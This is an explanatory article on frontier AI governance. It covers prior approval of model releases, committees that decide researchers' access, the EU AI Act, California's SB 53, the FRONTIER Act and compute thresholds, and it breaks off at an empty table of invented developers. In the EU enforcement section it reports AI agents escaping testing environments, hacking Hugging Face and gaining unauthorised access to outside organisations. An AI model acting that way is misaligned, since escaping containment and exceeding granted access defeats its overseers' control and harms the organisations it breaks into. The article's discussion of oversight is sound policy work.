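# Government approval of frontier AI model releases, and committees that decide researchers' access

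## What release approval and committee-run research access mean

Release approval requires the developer of a highly capable AI model to get permission from a public authority before making the model available to anyone outside the company. Committee-run research access means that a committee drawn from several groups, such as academics, civil society and industry, decides which outside researchers may study such a model, and how closely. Developers have mostly made both decisions alone.

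### Models, training and weights

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a survey from Stanford University, for any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A customer-service chatbot, a coding tool and a medical note-taker can all use the same model, and a flaw in it can carry over into all of them. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability of its time. Laws set different thresholds for this, and some writers include danger in the definition. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, count only foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, and they concede that their wording is too imprecise for a regulator to use.

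Such a model is a neural network, a very large web of connections, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Developers train a language model with software that feeds it enormous quantities of text, has it predict the next word or word fragment, and adjusts the weights after its mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In a cheaper second stage, called post-training, the developer uses further examples and feedback to make the model useful and, usually, to make it refuse dangerous requests.

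The finished weights are data that people can copy like any other. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. They can also train it further, which can remove the refusals that the developer put in.

### From internal use to published weights

Release means making a model available outside the developer. Developers also use models internally before release, and sometimes instead of releasing them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use highly capable models for their own AI research, with limited outside oversight. Users and journalists soon find problems in a released model, but nobody outside the developer can notice them in an internal one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) compares this with drug development, where companies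 must send trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing, long before any sale. A rule that applies only at release does not cover internal use, so Anderljung and colleagues raise the possibility of licensing a model's development as well as its release.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts forms of release into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven. The table below uses those seven and adds a column on what the developer can later take back.

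| Release option | What outsiders can do | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Nothing to take back |
| Hosted application | Use the model through an app or website | Access, for everyone at once |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software | Access, for everyone or for one customer |
| API with fine-tuning | Also train an adapted version through the interface | Access, including access to the adapted version |
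| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | No copy that someone has downloaded |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study and reuse the training method, within the licence | No copy that someone has downloaded |
| Fully open | The same, without limits on use | No copy that someone has downloaded |

The developer also chooses who gets the model and when. In a staged release, it starts with a small group or a small version of the model and widens access over weeks or months. Solaiman counts staged release as a level of its own, although it describes timing and can end at any of the other levels. Structured access means letting people use or study a model through a controlled interface without handing over the weights. An ordinary API is one form. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) suggest another in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, a secure computing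 environment where researchers could work with the weights themselves under the developer's supervision.

### Which releases a developer can undo

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls or rents. If someone discovers a danger, the developer can switch the model off, block particular customers, or replace it with a corrected version for all users, whether they want it or not.

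Publishing a model's weights, by contrast, has no "undo" function, as Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) put it in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Suppose someone discovers, a month after publication, that a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent. The developer can delete its own download page, and sharing sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down the copies they host. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers such takedowns a significant barrier to casual misusers. But anyone who already has a copy keeps it and can post it again elsewhere. The developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it, and people who want the instructions have reason not to install it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this irreversibility makes every step before release matter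 more.

A hosted release is not always fully reversible. Switching off the model does not recall the outputs users already have. These include material for distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can carry some of the stronger model's abilities beyond its developer's reach. Switching off the model also does not end access to it if someone else has the weights. In 2022 Stability AI gave people hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before publishing the weights. Solaiman notes that the weights leaked 12 days later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but it cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

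### Prior approval and the rules it resembles

Under prior approval, also called licensing or authorisation, a developer may not release a model, or in some designs may not train it, until an authority approves. Its distinguishing feature is that the developer cannot go ahead if the authority does nothing. New medicines are a familiar example. With rare exceptions, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before anyone sells it. The company has to show that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use, and the agency has to conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks.

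Other rules let the product go ahead unless somebody steps in:

- Notification obliges the seller to tell an authority, after which it may proceed. In the European Union a company must enter every cosmetic in an online portal before putting it on the market, according to HPRA's *Cosmetic Product Notification Portal (CPNP)*, a guidance page from Ireland's health products regulator.
- A publication duty obliges the seller to tell the public. Most packaged food in the United States must carry nutrition information, though the FDA does not approve the label.
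- In an audit, an independent examiner checks an organisation against a standard and reports the result, as accountants do every year with the books of a listed company. The company goes on trading in the meantime.
- Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards. A restaurant that poisons its customers may owe them damages, and the prospect of the bill is a reason to keep the kitchen clean.
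- Recall takes a product back, or has it repaired, after sale. The US car safety regulator, NHTSA, counts more than 390 million recalled vehicles since 1966. Manufacturers start many of these recalls themselves, and the regulator can force others through the courts.

These categories overlap, so a rule's name is a poor guide to its strength. A notification rule comes close to prior approval in practice if it includes a waiting period and a power to object. In the United States, for example, a maker of infant formula must send the FDA a submission at least 90 days before marketing a new product. The agency reviews the submission and may object, but it does not approve the formula.

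Reversibility matters most when a model has to be recalled. A carmaker has to write to owners and repair the brakes, but the developer of a hosted model can restrict or withdraw it directly. The developer could therefore carry out an emergency order, meaning an official order to suspend or restrict a model because of imminent danger. There is no equivalent for published weights. Anderljung and colleagues give three grounds for regulating frontier AI: models can spread rapidly, dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and misuse of a widely available model is hard to prevent.

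### Who decides which researchers get in

Outside researchers study models to find biases, security holes and dangerous abilities that the developer has missed or not disclosed. They need no one's permission to study a model whose weights are public, but with a closed model they depend on the developer for any access beyond an ordinary customer's account, and the developer can withdraw that access.

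Under the proposal, researchers who need special access to a model would apply to a committee instead of the developer. For example, a university team might want to measure how much a model would help an amateur grow a pathogen if it didn't refuse. The team would need a special version, because the model refuses such requests from ordinary accounts. At present, the team would ask the developer for that version, even though the results could reflect badly on its product. The committee, with members from several groups, would weigh the study's scientific value against the danger of handing out such a version.

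Proposals differ in how much the committee decides. Bommasani and colleagues wanted a neutral third party to choose who receives early access. The board that Liang and colleagues sketched a year later would only make recommendations. The developer would keep the final decision, but outsiders could see when it had overruled the board. This arrangement is considerably weaker, though people sometimes confuse the two.

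An access committee also has a narrower role than a licensing authority. It considers requests from researchers rather than developers, and its refusal stops one project rather than a whole product. A licensing authority can keep a model from the public, whereas an access committee exists largely to give more people access.

Release approval and committee-run research access address the same problem. The developer holds most of the evidence about a model because it trained the model, ran most of the tests and can see how people use it, but it also earns money from release and loses ground to rivals by waiting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes incentives to keep important information proprietary, and a pace of development that can lead developers to put speed ahead of risk management. On research access, Bommasani and colleagues warn that developers who pick their own testers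 invite charges of favouritism and of managing public opinion, and that testers may fear losing access if they publish something unflattering. These problems can arise without bad faith, since a company can sincerely believe its model is safe after running only the tests it thought of.

Dependence on the developer would continue under either proposal. Solaiman thinks developers are the most likely to understand their own systems, though judging the effects on society takes expertise that one organisation rarely has. Even with drugs, FDA experts mainly evaluate the results of trials that manufacturers run. An AI authority that worked the same way would start with the developer's own evidence, and researchers with independent access are among the few people who could tell it what that evidence leaves out.

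### Where the ideas came from

Both ideas come partly from the release of GPT-2, OpenAI's text-generating model. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the training data. It hoped to gain time to test for bias and prepare for misuse. It then released larger versions in stages, ending later that year with the full model of about 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI made each of these decisions itself. Solaiman's timeline of releases shows that developers, especially large companies, limited access to language models more often from then on. Academics also began to propose outside boards, starting with the "staged release board" of Bommasani and colleagues in 2021 and the review board of Liang and colleagues in 2022.

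Licensing reached national politics in 2023, the year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. That summer, Anderljung and colleagues, several of them staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, examined licensing in detail, and Seger and colleagues listed it among the ways governments could oversee open release. Congress did not take up licensing, and federal policy turned against regulation. Policy shifted again in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, the White House briefly considered reviewing such models before release, settled in June for a voluntary scheme, and on 12 June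 used export controls to block non-US citizens from Mythos and a second model, Fable.

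## Choosing between prior approval and weaker rules

The voluntary scheme that the White House settled on in June 2026 leaves developers free to release a model without anyone's permission. So do the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, two of the main laws on frontier models. People who want prior approval think such rules act too late. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some of the harms that a frontier model could cause are severe and hard to reverse, such as an epidemic that an amateur starts with a model's help.
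2. The developer knows far more about the model than the public does, so customers and voters cannot judge the danger for themselves.
3. Competition between developers rewards haste.
4. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability before release.

Therefore, the argument goes, a public authority should see the evidence before release and have the power to refuse.

The conclusion also depends on the assumptions that keeping a model off the market keeps its abilities away from the people who would misuse them, and that the authority would decide competently and fairly. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro denies both. Castro also disputes part of the argument's first premise, on the grounds that insecure software was a serious danger before frontier AI.

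Hardly anyone denies that developers know more than the public. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 with Scott Singer as lead writer, accepts this but proposes a milder remedy than prior approval, in which developers publish their evidence and governments check it. Its reservation is about timing, since rules written too early may entrench practices that don't work.

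Even people who favour regulation have reason to doubt the premise about tests. Anderljung and colleagues think it is nearly impossible to test a foundation model for everything it might do. Users keep finding new abilities after release, sometimes just by asking the model to reason step by step. A test can therefore show that a model is dangerous much more convincingly than it can show that a model is safe, so a failed test is enough to justify stopping a model, but a pass offers only limited reassurance.

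### Licensing as a last step

Anderljung and colleagues made a cautious case for licensing in 2023. They wanted governments to begin with safety standards, written with help from experts, academics and consumer representatives, and with disclosure, so that regulators could see what developers were doing. Voluntary certification could come next, but they expected it to be inadequate for frontier models and considered a supervisory authority that could demand information, inspect sites and impose fines.

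"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, treats licensing as the most stringent option, warranted only for the riskiest AI activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. It warns that licensing the models of that time could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

A licence could cover release, development or both. To get and keep a release licence, the developer would have to meet a set of safety standards. A development licence would apply earlier, and might require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. Reasons for starting this early include internal use of the model and theft of its weights, both of which can happen before a decision on release.

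The United States already controls some risky research in this way. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they fly, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and submit to inspections. But a development licence also applies to work whose results nobody knows yet, including research into making AI safer. Anderljung and colleagues worried about this and suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply.

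Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also placed approval late in a sequence of rules. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs. Later they would submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear operators do for power plants. After that, they might need permission to begin a run. Rules on release would develop in parallel. Companies would first share their own test results, then have their models tested independently, and eventually face a "release gate", where a regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training, so an unfavourable decision need not be final.

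Whether the time for licensing has come is debatable. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues did not think any model on the market had the severe capabilities they feared. By November 2026 Ziosi could describe once-hypothetical risks as documented: models had found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The condition about large-scale harm looks close to met for cyberattacks. The condition that other approaches be inadequate is harder to judge because those approaches are new. The EU, for example, could not enforce its rules on these models until August 2026.

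### Third Way's case for mandatory vetting

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left Washington think tank Third Way, argues that the United States should require approval now. A model that fails its review should stay off the market. Sexton grants that catastrophic harm from AI is still theoretical, but points out that the capabilities, above all in cybersecurity, are not. The memo asks for a scheme with eight attributes:

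- It would bind every developer that wants to release a frontier model in the United States.
- An independent evaluation before launch would answer the question of whether the model is safe to release.
- Evaluation would run throughout development and continue after release.
- Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get the model first.
- Any decision to block or release a model would have a time limit and be reversible as far as possible.
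- The public would see as much of the evaluation as practicable.
- Compliance would be light enough not to deter responsible competitors.
- The evaluation would draw on intelligence agencies and other bodies with classified information.

Some of these aims conflict. A decision based on classified evidence is hard to explain publicly, and a time limit on permission to release has little effect once the weights are public. The precedents for prior approval also vary in strength. Sexton lists cars, medicines and nuclear energy as products that the government vets before sale, but American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly intervenes afterwards.

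The memo is more persuasive about what happens without a statute. Developers can leave voluntary testing at any time, and it did not stop officials from issuing an export control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. Sexton thinks the government already has a standing veto over releases, but without published criteria or any assurance of equal treatment. This is a good argument for writing down when officials may block a model, but not necessarily for making every frontier model wait for permission. Congress could instead set limits on an emergency power and leave other releases alone. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, takes roughly that approach, with private verifiers who report imminent dangers. Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it.

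### Castro's objection, and how far it succeeds

The title of Castro's May 2026 piece for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, claims that approval would slow innovation without improving safety. The White House was considering mandatory review at the time.

Castro notes that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, while AI developers often release a new model within months. Approval would also give officials leverage over companies they dislike. Castro argues that Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up all the company's commercial releases. Developers would start competing for the regulator's favour as well as on product quality.

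Sexton's memo addresses both complaints, though it does not name Castro. Sexton concedes that agencies such as the FDA can take years, or even decades if the rules are too strict, and that giving the executive branch power over releases invites White House interference. One of Sexton's answers is to have licensed private auditors vet models. They might work faster and be more independent of politics, but developers would be paying them. The delay also depends on how Congress writes the law. The 90-day notice for infant formula shows that a review can have a fixed length, but even 90 days is a substantial part of a model's commercial life.

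Castro also rejects the comparison with drugs, arguing that a model is an information product closer to software or a book. American law generally punishes fraud or defamation after publication instead of requiring permission beforehand. The comparison with software or books works better for a model that answers questions than for one that can break into a computer network on its own. Punishment afterwards also works best when somebody can pay for the harm, which no company could do after a pandemic.

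The claim about safety is harder to answer. Other countries will keep producing frontier models, and anyone can download the open-weight ones. American developers would bear the burden while determined criminals used other models. Sexton's rule would apply to foreign developers that release models in the United States, but it would do little to stop people from downloading weights from a server abroad.

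A refusal could still give defenders time to prepare. Anderljung and colleagues compare it to security researchers keeping a newly found flaw secret until the manufacturer has a repair ready. They also found in 2023 that other developers commonly matched a new result within one to two years. The interval is probably shorter now, but a few months would be useful if defenders had the model in the meantime and used it to repair their software. The delay would help achieve Castro's own remedy, a radical improvement in cybersecurity. The benefit is less certain for biological weapons, because the human body cannot be updated like software. It would depend on other defences improving in that time, such as more DNA suppliers screening orders for dangerous sequences.

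Castro would keep the voluntary arrangement and give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, more money to evaluate models and develop safeguards for specific risks. Companies have mostly cooperated so far. The arrangement is weakest when a test finds something alarming and the developer wants to release the model anyway. Castro acknowledges that what the government does once it has access is the more important question, but does not propose giving it the power to stop a release.

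### The European Union's alternative

The EU does have such a power, and it does not require approval first. Its AI Act, a 2024 law, puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable foundation models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a copy of the relevant provision, sets out four of them. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by current methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
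- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that stem from development;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models;
- secure the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the legal threshold for such a model, or of learning that it will reach it. The Commission can therefore learn of the model during training.

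After that, the Commission has to take the initiative. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. *Article 93*, the provision on remedies, whose official text the European Commission publishes, allows it to ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue", and if the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding.

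The EU has early notice and a power to object, but no waiting period. A developer that has notified the Commission and done its own assessment can release the model the next day, so an official with doubts must act quickly or act after release. Acting after release may be good enough for a hosted model, but not for published weights.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change these dates for frontier models, though it has caused some confusion about them. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

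Enforcement began soon afterwards. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) considers this the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

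In one of those incidents an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. In another case an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office sent both companies formal requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests to leading providers included questions about security, such as whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

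The Commission may lack authority over these events. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and lawyers quoted in the press argue that the Act therefore does not cover testing. However, Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from development. The Commission could argue that, for a provider with models already on the market, this duty also applies to its laboratory work, but this is unsettled.

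A rule requiring approval only at release would have missed the same incidents, because an agent can escape during testing, before its developer has applied for approval. Only a rule that applies during development would have covered them, whether a licence requirement or a security duty that clearly includes unreleased models.

The EU's approach doesn't save the regulator much work either, because officials need much the same expertise to decide whether to withdraw a model as to decide whether to approve one. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising these models by 2030.

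### California's law on publication and reporting

California's SB 53 requires less of developers and officials than prior approval would. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect their models. They must also report serious incidents to the state, by deadlines that depend on severity. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

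The developer can release a model without an official first judging the framework adequate. Outside evaluation is also optional. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement to retain an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS. A developer now only has to disclose whether it used one. Illinois has since required outside evaluation in its own law, SB 315.

Publishing its safeguards can still change how a company behaves, because journalists, employees and state officials can then compare what it says with what it does. But this puts little pressure on a company that sets itself modest standards and meets them.

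Ziosi defends SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. The law produces information that later rules can use. The same report recommends that California build up independent evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. All of this assumes that early incidents will be survivable and instructive. That has held so far, but the first premise of the safety argument calls it into question.

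CSIS observes that the strictest state bills have failed, while moderate ones that mirror industry practice have become law. These outcomes are good evidence of what legislators can pass, but they provide very little evidence about which rules work.

### What each instrument costs when the authority is wrong

An authority can mistakenly stop a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. If it is slow or short of staff, prior approval delays every model, including the harmless ones, whereas the weaker rules let every model out.

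Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one frontier model in 50 would do $10 billion of damage before anyone could withdraw it, and that tests before release would catch half of these models. Requiring approval for every model would then prevent an average of $100 million of damage per model, and would be worthwhile if delay, paperwork and mistaken refusals cost less than that. If half of the damage would happen anyway through foreign models, as Castro's argument suggests, the benefit falls to $50 million. If developers would run the same tests voluntarily and hold back the models that failed, the benefit falls to zero.

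Nobody has reliable values for these quantities, and they differ between kinds of harm. Prior approval is easiest to defend for a narrow class of models that could cause extreme harm and whose dangerous abilities testers know how to look for. For most other models, the EU's approach offers much of the same protection with less delay. Developers must notify the regulator, which can get access to a model and order it withdrawn from the market, but this works only if the regulator has enough staff to use those powers.

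| Instrument | What it can prevent | Cost if the authority errs | When it is the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication and incident reporting, as in SB 53 | Careless practices that a company would not want to defend in public; repeats of known incidents | Wasted paperwork, or false comfort from a weak framework | Evidence is thin and standards are immature |
| Compulsory audit, as in Illinois | Gaps between what a developer promises and what it does | Fees and delay, or a clean report on a dangerous model | Auditors have clear standards to check against |
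| Liability | Harms that a developer can foresee and afford to pay for | Excessive awards deter useful releases; low ones leave victims without compensation | Harms are limited and traceable to one developer |
| Notification with power to restrict or recall, as in the EU | Further harm from a hosted model; some first harms, if officials act on early notice | A mistaken withdrawal disrupts users; a late one lets the harm continue | The developer hosts the model, and damage builds slowly enough to stop |
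| Approval before release | Public access to dangerous abilities that tests can detect | A mistaken refusal withholds a useful model; a mistaken approval lends official backing to a dangerous one | Harm would be extreme and irreversible, tests work, and no equivalent model is freely available |
| Approval before training | Theft, escape during testing and dangerous internal use, if the conditions are sound | A mistaken refusal stops research, including safety research, before anyone knows its results | The danger arises before release, and officials can judge it from a plan |

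## Deciding which models and developers need approval

A law that requires approval for only a narrow class of models has to define that class, ideally so that a developer can tell whether it needs permission before it spends money on training. Legislators and researchers have mostly considered four triggers: the amount of computation used in training, the size of the developer, the results of capability tests, and how far a model is behind the best models of its time.

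### Estimating training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the line. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. For an ordinary language model, the usual estimate is:

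training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly the weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with two used to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change.

- A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. It is above the EU's line and well below the FRONTIER Act's.
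- A model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which puts it above both.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count in the formula. A mixture model that has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just under the EU's threshold. Someone who put the full trillion into the formula would get 1.8 × 10²⁶ and wrongly conclude that the FRONTIER Act covers the model.

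The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) defend compute as a practical measure because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. Developers also know roughly how much compute they will use before training begins. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a proposal based on the American certification of aircraft, relies on this and would require developers to get authorisation before starting a training run above some large threshold. The proposal lists among its main difficulties that such a threshold may do a poor job of filtering out safe models.

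The computation used to train a model is hard to define precisely. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether the total should include computation spent on generating artificial training data, on runs that failed and restarted, or on experiments that added nothing. If a model keeps learning after release, it also isn't obvious when its training ends. A law can settle these questions, but states may settle them differently, and any rule gives developers a reason to rearrange their work so that less of it counts.

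Outsiders can't check the result very well either. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated from benchmark scores that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. When Epoch tried this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. GPT-4.5 could therefore be above or below the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and an authority would need OpenAI's own records to determine which.

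### Ways to stay below a compute threshold

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on selected examples, used to be a minor concern. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts its compute at typically less than 1 percent of that used in the original training. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) found that fine-tuning produced a statistically significant performance gain, about 2 percent, once it reached 14.4 percent of the original compute. They suggested counting fine-tuning compute when it exceeds 15 percent of the original. But developers now use far more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding its successes. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers thought by mid-2025 that training after the first stage took 10 to 20 percent of total training compute.

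The FRONTIER Act counts the operations used in both the original training run and later training, such as reinforcement learning. A developer that trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and then adds 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning therefore crosses the threshold. But this wording may be too broad. On one reading, a hospital that downloads a frontier model and adapts it to write patient notes might count as having trained a frontier model, because its total would include the original training run.

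Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is harder to deal with. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators assume it cuts training compute by up to tenfold. On that assumption, a model distilled with 3 × 10²⁵ operations could match one trained from scratch with 3 × 10²⁶. The FRONTIER Act doesn't appear to count the stronger model's compute, because the distilled model is a new model rather than a modification. Counting it would formally close this loophole, but plenty of ordinary training data now contains text that other models wrote, so it would be difficult to define what counts as distillation. A related technique, starting a larger model from a smaller one's weights, saves 20 to 76 percent of training compute.

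A developer can also shift computation from training to inference, when the model is used. The model might reason for longer, or produce many answers and select the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation at inference can make up for a roughly hundredfold cut in training computation. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations could then do some of the work of one trained with 10²⁶, if the user is willing to pay for the extra computation. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that the EU's threshold, the revoked US executive order of 2023 and the UK's emerging code of practice all leave out inference.

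Ball and Ramakrishnan report that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024, could beat many frontier models at coding. Yet Epoch thinks its training probably took less than 10²⁵ operations.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference compute in any measure of performance, as do Pistillo and Villalobos. This would work for comparing test results, but it works badly as a trigger for approval, because the authority decides whether a model needs a licence before users decide how long to run it. If the weights are published, only the users know how long they run it.

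How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Pistillo and Villalobos based their estimates of the savings on experiments that weren't designed to measure them. The developers with the strongest models have also mostly wanted more training compute, so their best models tend to exceed a fixed threshold anyway. The more predictable problem is that other developers' models exceed it too.

### How many models an authority would have to review

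*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that only one model on the EU market had officially crossed 10²⁵ FLOP as of July 2024, with perhaps a handful more by outside estimates. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 by the end of that year. Epoch's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33, and Epoch could not rule out another 22. The official figure should eventually be better than these, because Article 52 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to confidentiality.

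xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across scenarios) and 235 by 2030 (61 to 528). The middle projection implies nearly 70 new models a year between those dates. If each review took 90 days, an authority would have about 17 open at any time.

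An agency with the FDA's staff could manage that, but a new office would find it hard. The forecast may also underestimate the work, because Epoch counts only notable, publicly known models and treats a model and the versions trained from it as one. For example, it counts the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1 together, although an authority might well want to examine R1 separately. But the forecast covers the whole world, and some of these models will never be sold in the country concerned.

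Many of the models will not be near the frontier by then, and some will have disappointed from the start. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch's Josh You, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute threshold, and would require a review at least every two years. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or about 25-fold in two years. Lowering the threshold would take another act of Congress, even if better methods made 10²⁵ operations enough to train a dangerous model.

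### The case for regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should cover large companies instead of individual models. Their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, written before Ball joined the White House science office, takes no position on how strict the rules should be.

In their view, much of the danger arises outside any one model. A company might let a rival state steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, none of which crosses a threshold. A capable agent that lacks information about pathogens could become dangerous when combined with a weaker model that has it. American law already treats banks in roughly this way, because a failure anywhere in a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

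A trigger based on a developer's spending also has practical advantages. Companies change more slowly than models, and a legislator can understand a spending figure without understanding reinforcement learning. A high enough figure exempts start-ups. As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest $1 billion a year in actual or planned spending on developing advanced general-purpose models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect two objections. The first is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators have long treated companies split up this way as one, and with so few companies at the frontier an attempt would be easy to notice. The second, more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to small developers. They admit they have no very good answer beyond making society more resilient.

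One advantage of regulating developers according to their size is that nobody has to define a "new model", because a company could report at regular intervals on whatever it had discovered. Prior approval is harder to design this way. Developer size can determine which companies have to apply, but if a licensed company updates its model every week, the law must still specify which updates need a new decision.

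### Six developers under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act combines a compute threshold with the size of the developer. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out the duties of its three tiers, each of which adds to the one below:

- A frontier developer has trained a frontier model or begun to. It must publish a report on each new one it deploys and tell the government about serious incidents.
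- A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending. It must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending. It must also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a licensed private body that assesses its control of catastrophic risk.

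Both sums cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. The six developers below are invented.

| Developer | Largest training run | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
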